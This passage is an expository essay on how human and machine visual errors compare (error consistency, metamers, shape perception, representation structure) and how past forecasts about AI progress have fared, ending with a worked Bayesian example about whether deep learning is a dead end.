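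Two viewers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 pictures right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 80 pictures, κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. In that case, 10 of the 20 mistakes each viewer makes are shared, compared with about 4 expected by chance.

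A κ of 1 means that two viewers make exactly the same mistakes, and 0 means that their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance. Two cashiers who each miss 5 forged banknotes out of 100, but never the same one, agree on 90% of the notes, but their κ is about −0.05.

The measure has two weaknesses. First, a high κ doesn't prove that two viewers use the same method, since different methods can give the same results. Quicksort and Mergesort, two standard programs for putting a list in order, work differently and always give the same result. Second, κ can't reach 1 if one viewer is more accurate than the other. If a person gets 80% of the pictures right and a network gets 95%, they can agree on at most 85%, even if the person also makes all the network's mistakes. They would be expected to agree on 77% if their mistakes were independent, so κ can't exceed 0.35.

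In 2020, sixteen networks trained on ImageNet had a κ close to zero with people on outline drawings and on pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. The networks agreed with one another more than people did. CORnet-S, whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system, did no better, although it then led a benchmark that includes predicting how brain cells respond to pictures. On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, its κ with people was 0.066, compared with 0.068 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.331 between people.

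### More accurate than people, with different mistakes

A year later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 52 networks, including transformers, CLIP and several that had learned without labels. The researchers tested 90 people in a darkened room. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a mask, and the person chose one of 16 categories. The study collected 85,120 answers on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes, rotated pictures and noisy ones. Because several people saw the same pictures, the researchers could also measure how often people share mistakes.

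| Network | Training pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | About 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101x1) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

ViT-L and Noisy Student were more accurate than people on average, Noisy Student by a wide margin. But Noisy Student's mistakes were less human-like than those of ResNet-50, a far weaker network.

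The averages combine two different patterns. On the five sets where people were still more accurate than the networks (sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and pictures with conflicting shape and texture), more accurate networks also made more human-like mistakes. On sketches, a few networks trained on very large datasets shared more mistakes with people than with standard networks. On the other twelve sets, where networks had overtaken people, further gains in accuracy didn't make their mistakes more human-like. This may be partly arithmetic, since the highest κ a network can have with people falls as its accuracy rises above theirs.

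The networks' mistakes depended more on their training pictures than on their architecture. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 have different architectures, but both were trained on ImageNet, and the κ between them on outline drawings was 0.68. It was only 0.10 between two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures and the other on the repainted ones. The difference was much smaller on silhouettes, where the two figures were 0.71 and 0.67. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures find the same shortcuts.

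Changing the training goal had mixed results. The eight networks that learned without labels behaved much like ordinary ones, and the best of them did better because of how their developers had altered the training pictures. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks relied more on shape, as people do, but became less like people in another way, because they coped worse with ordinary changes to a picture. Turning a picture by 90 degrees, for example, cut their accuracy by 50%.

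These results come from quick glances. The researchers showed the pictures only briefly and added the mask because the networks process a picture in a single pass. With more time, people would probably have done better, and they might have made different mistakes.

### Taking away the fine detail

Later measurements gave similar results. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distortions chosen to be unfamiliar even to networks trained on much of the web, found κ values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and networks. It describes the remaining differences as quite large.

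Part of the difference comes from fine detail in the pictures. Imagen had set a record with a κ of 0.31, which Jaini and his co-authors thought might be due to its training to draw pictures or to the noise involved. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed that Imagen first shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes such detail. So they blurred the test pictures before giving them to a version of CLIP, without retraining it. Its κ rose from 0.28 to 0.37, halving its gap to the level of agreement between people, and its preference for shape over texture also increased.

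The blur that worked best leaves roughly as much detail as people can pick up in a fifth of a second, since the eye and early visual processing filter out fine detail at such short exposures. The networks had been getting more detail than the people they were compared with, so some of what looked like a different way of seeing was a difference in the input. Blurring may also have helped by bringing the network's accuracy closer to people's, which raises the maximum possible κ.

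Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested how 45 models, including recent multimodal ones, group what they see. Gestalt psychologists described the rules people follow, such as grouping dots of the same colour and recognising an object from an incomplete shape. In one task, the models and ten people named 80 filled black silhouettes. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, who got about 72% right, but only four of those 34 shared as many mistakes with people as people shared with one another (κ = 0.489). Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score.

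Across the 45 models, more accurate models tended to be slightly more human-like, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between accuracy and κ, although the title suggests the opposite. Still, accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model makes human mistakes. Models that resembled people on one grouping task often didn't on another, so seeing like a person may not be a single property.

### Pictures that only a network recognises

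People and networks can also differ in what they treat as the same. Yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light are physically different but look identical to people. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks. They adjusted random noise step by step until one layer of a network responded to it almost exactly as it did to a real photograph, such as one of a dog. The later layers received nearly the same numbers for both images, so the network labeled both "dog".

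Metamers matched to one of a network's later layers often looked like noise, and people usually couldn't recognise them. Other networks often couldn't either, so each network had its own peculiarities. Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but they were still imperfect.

Metamers are different images that a network or a person responds to in the same way. A network's metamers are often unrecognisable to people, which is strong evidence that networks and people ignore different things. It is weaker evidence of a practical limit, because a photograph of the real world will almost never happen to be a metamer of a dog. People have strange metamers too. If someone stares at the centre of a picture, researchers can scramble much of the detail towards its edges without the person noticing.

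*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, makes the broadest case that networks see differently from people. Many scientists regard deep networks as the best models of human vision because they predict people's answers and brain activity better than other models do. Bowers and his colleagues reply that a network can make good predictions for the wrong reasons. If most pictures of animals have grass in them, a network that responds to grass will partly predict the activity of a brain region that responds to animals. They want researchers to run experiments that change one thing at a time, as psychologists do, and argue that networks explain almost none of the findings from such experiments. CORnet-S fits their criticism, since it scored highly on predicting brain activity but made the same mistakes as an ordinary network.

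The journal published replies alongside the article. One group, led by Tal Golan, argued that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses about vision, so the failure of one network refutes only one hypothesis. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms* (2023) proposes a remedy within deep learning. Another group, led by James DiCarlo, wanted critics and defenders to agree on common tests for models that work directly from images.

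Controlled experiments can mislead too. In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. At that point, a tiny reduction lowered people's accuracy by 0.71 on average, but that of computer programs by only 0.14. The researchers concluded that people use features that the programs lacked. But they had chosen the pictures by finding where people fail. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a later experiment that used pictures chosen by finding where a network fails. The network's accuracy dropped a fair amount, and people's only a little.

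Bowers and his critics disagree about how to explain human vision. How capable a machine can become is a separate question, because a network could be an excellent vision system even if it were a very poor model of human vision.

### Where machines have moved closer to people

Until recently, people were clearly better than machines at judging the 3D shape of objects. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, used a test with three pictures. Two show the same object from different angles, the third shows a different but similar object, and the viewer has to find the odd one out. Some objects are chairs or cars, and others are abstract shapes that nobody has seen before.

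Researchers tested VGGT, a network trained on several pictures of the same scene to predict how far away each point is, where the camera was, and how confident it is in those predictions. Each test question asked which of three pictures was the odd one out. The researchers measured VGGT's confidence on each pair and chose the picture that gave low confidence with both of the others. They hadn't trained VGGT on this task. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0 and people scored 78.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DINOv2, a network trained on single pictures, scored 28.5.

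DINOv2 also supplies the first stage of VGGT, so the improvement came from VGGT's later training. This supports the argument for different training data and goals, since the architecture is an ordinary transformer with no geometry built in. But training on several views isn't enough by itself. Of the four models of this type that the researchers tested, only VGGT matched people.

People and VGGT also had trouble with the same questions. People got 63% right in the group of questions where VGGT was least confident and 92.5% in the group where it was most confident. They also took about a second longer on questions that VGGT solved only in its later layers. These comparisons average over groups of questions, which makes the pattern look much neater than it does for single answers. After the researchers allowed for VGGT's confidence, the correlation between the layer at which it solved a question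 and people's response time was only 0.16. The researchers also point out that some questions may be hard whatever method is used. Unlike VGGT, people move their eyes around the pictures.

Brain recordings show a weaker resemblance. *Do Models See in Line with Human Vision?* (Xiao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used the internal numbers of 32 models to predict electrical activity recorded from the scalps of ten people as they looked at pictures. Models that did better on visual tasks generally predicted the activity better, but the highest correlation was about 0.26, which corresponds to only 7% of the variation in the signal. Scalp recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would fall well short of a correlation of 1. Bowers and his co-authors also distrust this kind of evidence, because a prediction can succeed for the wrong reason.

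Other researchers have deliberately made networks more human-like. Networks often capture fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, but do worse at broad ones, such as between animals and vehicles. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues trained one network to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three objects, then used it to reorganise the internal descriptions of several others. The adjusted networks agreed better with people's judgments, learned new categories better from few examples, and coped better with distribution shift. This experiment matters more than most of the others here because the researchers changed the networks' internal organisation and found that their ability changed too.

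*AppCon-Bench* (2026) found that models with 27 to 38 billion weights agreed with people's judgments of materials more than smaller models did. People were still better at matching materials across pictures, but several of the larger models did as well as people or better on a task with no reference picture to match.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a much wider comparison in *COGGYM*. They converted 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models. The experiments cover common-sense judgments, such as what will happen when objects collide or who is to blame for an accident. The researchers compared the models' average answers with people's using R², the square of the correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of averages rise and fall together perfectly.

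| Material | Best model's fit to people | Fit between two halves of the human data |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger and newer models match people's answers more closely, but the match has improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and programming. Vision can't be the main reason models differ from people, because the best match on images is almost the same as on text. Many of the questions also have no correct answer, so a model that blames the driver when most people blame the cyclist hasn't made a mistake in the usual sense.

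### Aeroplanes and birds

People often answer the claim that a machine must work like a brain to be intelligent by pointing out that aeroplanes don't flap their wings but fly faster and farther than any bird. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig make this comparison in their AI textbook, noting that people succeeded in building flying machines after they stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics.

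Of the 52 vision networks in the 2021 study, Noisy Student was the most accurate on altered pictures, even though its mistakes were among the least human-like. This suggests that unusual mistakes are not a reliable sign that a network's abilities are limited.

A model that sees differently from people may also lack a human weakness. In one of Athreya and Malladi's tasks, models counted the colours in a scatterplot. People start to lose track somewhere between 6 and 12 colours. The models varied enormously in how well they counted, but none of the families tested showed the human pattern. If a model could count 15 colours correctly, making it lose track at ten, as a person might, would make it worse.

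The aeroplane argument proves only that a different mechanism can do as well. Many machines that failed to fly also worked differently from birds. And although an airliner flies faster and farther than a pigeon, it can't land on a branch or take off from a windowsill. Someone who measured only speed and distance would miss this, just as someone who tests a network only on clear photographs might miss what it can't do.

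### The skull that can't open its mouth

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, makes the most direct argument that a network's internal structure matters even when its output is perfect. It compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the x and y coordinates of a point and outputs the colour there. Running it for every point produces the whole picture.

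Two such networks can draw the same face in very different ways. Suppose one first discards the sign of x, so that −3 and 3 both become 3. It then needs only one set of weights for an eye, and the eye appears on both sides. The other might learn the left eye and the right eye separately. The faces are identical, but if you change the weights that set the size of an eye, both eyes grow in the first face and only one grows in the second.

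Kumar and his co-authors call the good kind of structure a unified factored representation. A network with this structure stores a regularity such as symmetry once and keeps different features separate. In a fractured entangled representation, the network stores the same regularity in several unconnected pieces, and changing one feature disturbs others. The researchers hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce the second kind, and that this could harm generalisation, creativity and the ability to keep learning.

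Their examples of good structure come from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program made variations of the networks that had drawn them. Over many rounds, visitors arrived at pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, though no one had set these as goals. The researchers then used ordinary gradient training to teach networks with the same architecture to draw the same pictures.

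The trained networks reproduced the pictures almost perfectly, and the researchers then changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the trained network, similar changes mostly warped the skull in ways that made no sense. Both networks would have scored nearly full marks on a test of the finished picture.

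This shows clearly that two networks can perform equally well and still have very different structures. It is much weaker evidence about large models, partly because it covers only three pictures. The trained network saw only one skull, with its mouth in one position, so nothing in its data indicated that the jaw can move. Training on thousands of skulls would have favoured representing the jaw separately. The Picbreeder networks had an advantage because visitors kept choosing among variations. A network whose variations were usually a mess would have been less likely to survive, so the process may have favoured good structure as well as good pictures.

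The monkey with the guitar suggests that large image generators separate features to some extent. The paper presents its idea as a hypothesis, and doesn't measure how fractured large models are or how much this harms their performance. The results of Muttenthaler and his co-authors support part of the hypothesis, since models with better internal organisation also performed better on unfamiliar pictures. But that better organisation came from further training, which suggests that engineers can repair a poor structure within deep learning.

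### When a difference becomes a limit

A difference in mechanism predicts a failure when the machine relies on something that will change. The network that identified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant did well as long as texture and shape matched. Marcus's network copied even numbers perfectly because their last binary digit never changed. In both cases, someone who knew what the network relied on could have predicted where it would fail.

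In *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), people and models watched 20-second clips of two people talking and judged whether the pair already knew each other. Half of the 96 pairs did. The best model got 66.7% right and the majority vote of the human viewers got 71.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the model leaned heavily towards answering "strangers". It correctly identified 91.7% of the strangers but only 41.7% of the pairs who knew each other, while the human vote correctly identified 74.5% of the strangers and 70.2% of the pairs who knew each other.

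Suppose someone uses the model at a family reunion where nine out of ten pairs know each other. If those rates stay the same, the model will be right 0.9 × 41.7% + 0.1 × 91.7% = 46.7% of the time, and the human vote about 70.6%. At a conference where nine out of ten pairs are strangers, the model would score 86.7% and the human vote 74.1%. The similar scores on the balanced test hid this difference, which could help or hurt depending on where people use the model. The difference would also be fairly easy to correct, because the model could tell the two kinds of pair apart almost as well as the human vote could, by a standard measure that ignores any leaning toward one answer. The model mainly needs to require less evidence before answering "familiar".

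A machine's differences from people also limit it when its task depends on human judgments. A model that rates how easy charts are to read has to identify the ones that will confuse readers, and a model that writes an apology has to predict whom people will blame. For tasks like these, the low scores in Wu and colleagues' comparison are direct evidence of a weakness. A program that checks X-rays for fractures doesn't need to share people's judgments. It may be more useful if it makes different mistakes from the radiologist, because each can then catch what the other misses.

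Someone who argues that a machine is limited because its mechanism is strange should be able to describe a situation in which the mechanism will fail. Researchers can often test the machine in that situation, and the result is better evidence than the strangeness. The harder cases are those that nobody can test yet, such as whether a model with a fractured structure will struggle to learn a task that doesn't exist today. Knowledge of the mechanism would be most valuable in those cases, but so far the main evidence comes from images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

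## How well predictions based on such gaps have fared

People have long seen machines misread pictures and predicted that human-level intelligence was far off. Many of those predictions are now old enough to check, as are many from people who saw machines do well on pictures and expected the rest of human-level intelligence to follow soon.

### What became of Karpathy's photograph

Karpathy set no date in 2012 when he wrote that computers were very far from understanding the president's foot on the scale, so nobody can simply call him right or wrong. But researchers kept testing new models on the photograph. In May 2022 Roman Ring of DeepMind tried it on Flamingo, an early multimodal model. According to The Decoder, Karpathy called the result "not exactly convincing, but cute". Some answers were wrong, and the questions had strongly guided the model. He couldn't tell whether it really got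 the joke, but he thought it was "clearly on track to".

OpenAI released GPT-4 ten months later. Karpathy, who had just rejoined the company, wrote on Twitter that the model had solved his photograph. He also worried that the training data might have included his blog post, which explains the joke piece by piece. In that case, GPT-4 could have repeated his explanation without working out the joke. A famous picture stops being a good test once explanations of it are widespread online. GPT-6 Astra still fails nearly half of the newer questions that Guo and colleagues wrote about what pictures imply.

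If GPT-4's answer counts, "very far" turned out to be about ten and a half years. Because the forecast contained no number, people can disagree about whether that is far.

Karpathy's reasons held up less well than his estimate of how far AI had to go. He doubted that more data would be enough and suspected that computers might need bodies. GPT-4 had no body, and its developers relied heavily on more data and computing power. However, the transformer may count as one of the crucial pieces he thought were missing.

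In October 2025, he told Dwarkesh Patel that agents able to do everything a human colleague does were about a decade away, according to ishankhire's notes. He based this estimate on how long earlier problems had taken to solve. He expected researchers to go on training large networks with backpropagation, so he didn't think deep learning was a dead end.

Karpathy was much harsher about the agents of the day, calling the industry's results "slop" (Alberto, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*). Within two months, his own habits had changed. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he did about 80% of his programming by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. He still complained that they built on wrong assumptions without checking and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

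He now works for Anthropic, which sells such agents, but he had changed his mind months before he joined in May 2026. In October he wrote that a small group of professionals was experiencing "the vertigo of the curve going vertical", according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. He gave no new date for AGI in that post. His verdict on the agents was out of date by the new year, but his ten-year forecast still has nine years to run and may prove right.

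### Claims about what models could not do

In January 2020 Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-2, an early language model, failed at sums as simple as 2 + 1, and concluded that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Four months later OpenAI described GPT-3, a much larger model of nearly the same design. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error and got three-digit sums right about 80% of the time when the prompt included a few worked examples.

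In January 2022, Yann LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that pushing a table also moves the object on it, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could correctly answer what happens to the object. The interview was on the web by then, but the model could also answer variants with other objects and furniture.

The best-documented case is a bet about image generators. In June 2022, DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked to put the lipstick on the fox, it tended to put it on the astronaut. Scott Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A reader called Vitor replied that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning it would take general intelligence.

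Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes the terms of their bet. They chose five prompts, such as one for a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, and agreed to give each one to the best available image generator ten times on 1 June 2025. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. They also named a judge in case they disagreed.

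| Date | Generator | Prompts solved |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5, by Alexander's own count |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 |

Vitor lost the three-year bet, but Alexander was too optimistic when he announced in September 2022, after only three months, that he had won. A team of professional data labellers looked at the pictures and disagreed, partly because they thought the robot farmer's basketball was more orange than red.

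The terms were also fairly easy for the machine to meet. If a generator gets a scene right in only one picture out of ten, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. Such a generator would succeed on three or more of the five prompts about 77% of the time, so a win could have meant very little. But GPT-4o produced all five scenes on the first try, though it still made mistakes on a longer prompt that Alexander wrote afterwards.

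In all three cases the critic accurately described a real failure but was wrong about how long it would last. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, apparently Marcus, argued that publicly known examples are a poor test of broad abilities because developers can train on them. That is an equally good reason not to take a corrected example as proof of understanding or the original failure as proof that a model could never understand.

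### Radiologists and driverless cars

Geoffrey Hinton made the opposite mistake in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

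Reading images took up only 36% of radiologists' time in a study of three hospitals that Mousa cites. A program that took over all of it would have left the other 64% of the work, including talking to patients and other doctors. Networks also do worse on scans from hospitals they haven't learned from. Hinton had seen machines closing a gap in recognition and inferred that they would soon close the gap in a whole occupation. People who conclude from a recognition failure that deep learning is a dead end make a similar jump in the other direction.

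Car makers missed their dates by even more. In August 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride services by 2021. It closed its self-driving venture in 2022 without having sold one. In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis for 2020.

Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work on vision from 2017 to 2022. In his experience, each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of time. If each takes two years, a car that handles 90% of trips without help after two years needs eight more to reach 99.999%. Someone who extrapolates from an impressive video of the car at 90% will be far too optimistic.

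Sceptics can also declare victory too early. In January 2024, after the authorities had ordered one company, Cruise, to take its robotaxis off the streets, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described the doubters as "ultimately validated". Waymo kept operating, and its service has grown enormously since then. The same article quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be "just around the corner". It had not arrived by late 2026.

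### Records that include the dull cases

A list of famous failed predictions can't show whether sceptics or optimists are wrong more often, because people retell predictions that were memorably wrong. They rarely retell correct ones, such as a 2016 forecast that radiologists would still have jobs in 2021. Comparing the two groups requires recording all their forecasts before the outcomes are known and grading every one.

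On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he grades them every New Year's Day, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). He labelled each one as happening by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime, which he took to end in 2050 (*Rodney Brooks Prediction Scorecard for 2023*, 2023).

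Brooks predicted that by 2020 the popular press would carry stories that the era of deep learning was over. Such stories did appear, including one in MIT Technology Review in January 2019, shortly before GPT-3. But the prediction was about press coverage, and the stories do not show that the era was in fact over.

The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, grades all its own forecasts. Of the 69 for the years up to 2026, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. That is 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. We can't say whether this is good without knowing how likely each event seemed beforehand, because 48% would be excellent for unlikely events and poor for near certainties.

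*2025 in AI predictions* grades forecasts by many people. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of ten named tasks by the end of 2025, and he was right. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The paper rates this false "in the relevant sense", because counting lines is a poor way to measure programming. Another forecaster expected an agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement.

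In a much larger check, davegoldblatt extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 of Marcus's newsletter posts and had Claude and ChatGPT compare them with the evidence as of March 2026. More were right than wrong, and the specific technical criticisms did best. The result calls for caution because language models did the grading, but it fits the examples from 2020 and 2022, in which the critics were right about the faults of existing systems and wrong about the future. On the optimists' side, Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, recalls an earlier review of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, which found both their predictions and their reasoning generally wrong.

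All such tallies are incomplete, because they rarely include vague claims such as "deep learning is a dead end". *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades the forecasts in an essay that expected very fast progress, points out that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade.

### How well experts judge the distance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" that people who called AGI decades away were mostly reacting to how unimpressive present systems felt and how hard it was to imagine getting there with present tools. That feeling is a poor guide, because people still have it shortly before a breakthrough. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for another fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear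 chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and three years later he built the first reactor.

These are memorable blunders too, and Yudkowsky could have found inventors who felt close to success and never got there. But his argument doesn't depend on these examples. If a problem can feel just as hard three years before a breakthrough as fifty years before, you can't use that feeling to judge how far away the breakthrough is. The feeling is also no reason to think the breakthrough is near.

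Yudkowsky also recalled a conference panel of prominent researchers who had spoken confidently about AGI being far away. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that unloads a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named Winograd schemas, questions such as who "they" refers to in "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". Systems were then getting 50–60% right, and the panellist was confident they wouldn't reach 80–90% in that time. That forecast appears to have held, but only narrowly, since a deep network reached 90% in 2019. The panellists had been much surer that AGI was far away than that AI would fail at any particular task.

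In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made. They also drew on psychological research into when experts deserve trust. Unlike weather forecasters, who learn within a day whether they were right, people who predict AGI may wait a whole career to find out.

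Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predicted dates looked just like those of amateurs, came from a spreadsheet error. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts noticed that their published data didn't record who was an expert and traced the finding to the error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was a mistake. The predicted dates still cluster, which suggests that many forecasters were expressing a feeling about the future more than calculating anything.

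In a more recent survey of 475 researchers, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in March 2025, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). Sceptics often cite this figure, but it doesn't measure how many researchers think deep learning is a dead end. LeCun would answer "unlikely", and so would someone who expects success from a new training goal or from an architecture with better memory.

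The wording of a question can change a forecast by decades. Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and an even chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer together.

The Forecasting Research Institute has checked how well experts predict progress on benchmarks. In 2022 it collected forecasts from specialists and from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions. Three years later it looked at four AI questions that had been resolved. On average, the specialists had assigned a probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the specialists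 had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Two companies' models achieved this in July 2025.

In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Experts on its panel expected AGI by 2050, and superforecasters expected it by 2047, assuming it arrives this century at all. To count as AGI, AI would have to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts who are too pessimistic about benchmarks could still be right about this date, because progress on a task doesn't always carry over to a whole occupation. Radiologists, for example, kept their jobs while programs got steadily better at reading scans.

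### An example with invented numbers

So an impression of distance deserves some weight, but how much? Bayes' rule gives a way to work it out. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose there are 1,000 possible histories in which deep learning is a dead end and 1,000 in which it isn't, so the starting probability of a dead end is 50%. Suppose also that a large gap between human and machine vision remains today in 950 of the dead-end histories.

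Anna thinks a gap would be normal at this stage even if deep learning works, so she expects a gap in 800 of the histories where it does. Of the 1,750 histories with a gap, 950 are dead ends, or 54%, so seeing the gap has hardly changed her mind. Ben thinks a working approach would have mastered vision by now, and expects a gap in only 300 of the histories where deep learning works. For him, 950 of the 1,250 histories with a gap are dead ends, or 76%.

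Suppose they then learn that the gap has been narrowing rapidly under the same methods. Both think this would happen in 30% of the dead-end histories with a gap and in 70% of the others. They allow 30% rather than zero for the dead ends because an approach can improve a great deal before it stops, like Dreyfus's hill climber. Anna is left with 285 dead-end histories and 560 others, so her probability of a dead end is 34%. Ben has 285 and 210, so his is 58%.

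| Probability of a dead end | Anna (a gap has a 0.8 chance on a working path) | Ben (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
| After seeing the gap | 54% | 76% |
| After seeing it narrow | 34% | 58% |

The two sides saw the same evidence and agreed about what would happen if deep learning were a dead end. They disagreed only about how likely a large gap would be by now if deep learning works. People who argue from the strangeness of machine vision seldom discuss that probability. They explain at length why a dead end would produce such failures, but their opponents can accept that explanation and still think deep learning works.

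One argument for a high number like Anna's is that machines don't have to acquire abilities in the same order as people. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no robot could reliably clear a table. Another is that developers have put much of their effort into text and code. In Ben's favour, vision research has had money, talent and billions of pictures since 2012, and people find seeing so easy that it seems an odd ability to leave until last. If perception and reasoning share the same machinery, as Alexander's biologist thought, a model with strong reasoning and weak sight is even more surprising.

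How strongly a gap suggests that deep learning is a dead end depends partly on how researchers found it. If they search through thousands of questions for ones that models fail, they will probably find some whether or not deep learning is a dead end. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the failures are weak evidence however bad they look. A gap on tasks that researchers chose without looking at the models' answers is much better evidence.

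It is also easy to count the same evidence several times. Suppose that texture bias, trouble with noise and trouble with overturned chairs each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the three ratios gives 3.4, which would raise a probability of 50% to 77%. But if all three problems come from training on too few kinds of pictures, they are closer to a single observation, which would raise it only to 60%. The same is true of the improvements, since one larger collection of pictures may have fixed all three problems.

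In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) argues that calculating with guesses only makes them look solid. One step in the detailed forecast *AI 2027* rested on four possibilities with probabilities of 15%, 25%, 30% and 30%. He thought these were so close to 25% each because the forecasters had little idea which was most likely. His objection applies to this whole exercise, since Anna's 34% is no more reliable than her guess of 0.8. Anna and Ben can still use the calculation to find out which guess matters most and focus their argument on it.

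### Turning the intuition into a forecast

Lunt admits that his predictions for the end of 2027 come from intuition. Some are easy to check, such as his prediction that he still won't be able to buy a car that spares him from driving. It is harder to check his prediction that language models will still make basic mistakes that a five-year-old would never make, because a determined critic will probably find such a mistake in any system and fans can dismiss it as an exception.

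A better prediction names a specific task, such as following a rope through a tangle and listing the labels along it, rather than "seeing like a person". The forecaster should say who makes the test pictures and keep them private until the test, so that nobody can train on them. The number of tries, the tools allowed, and the limits on time and money per picture also matter.

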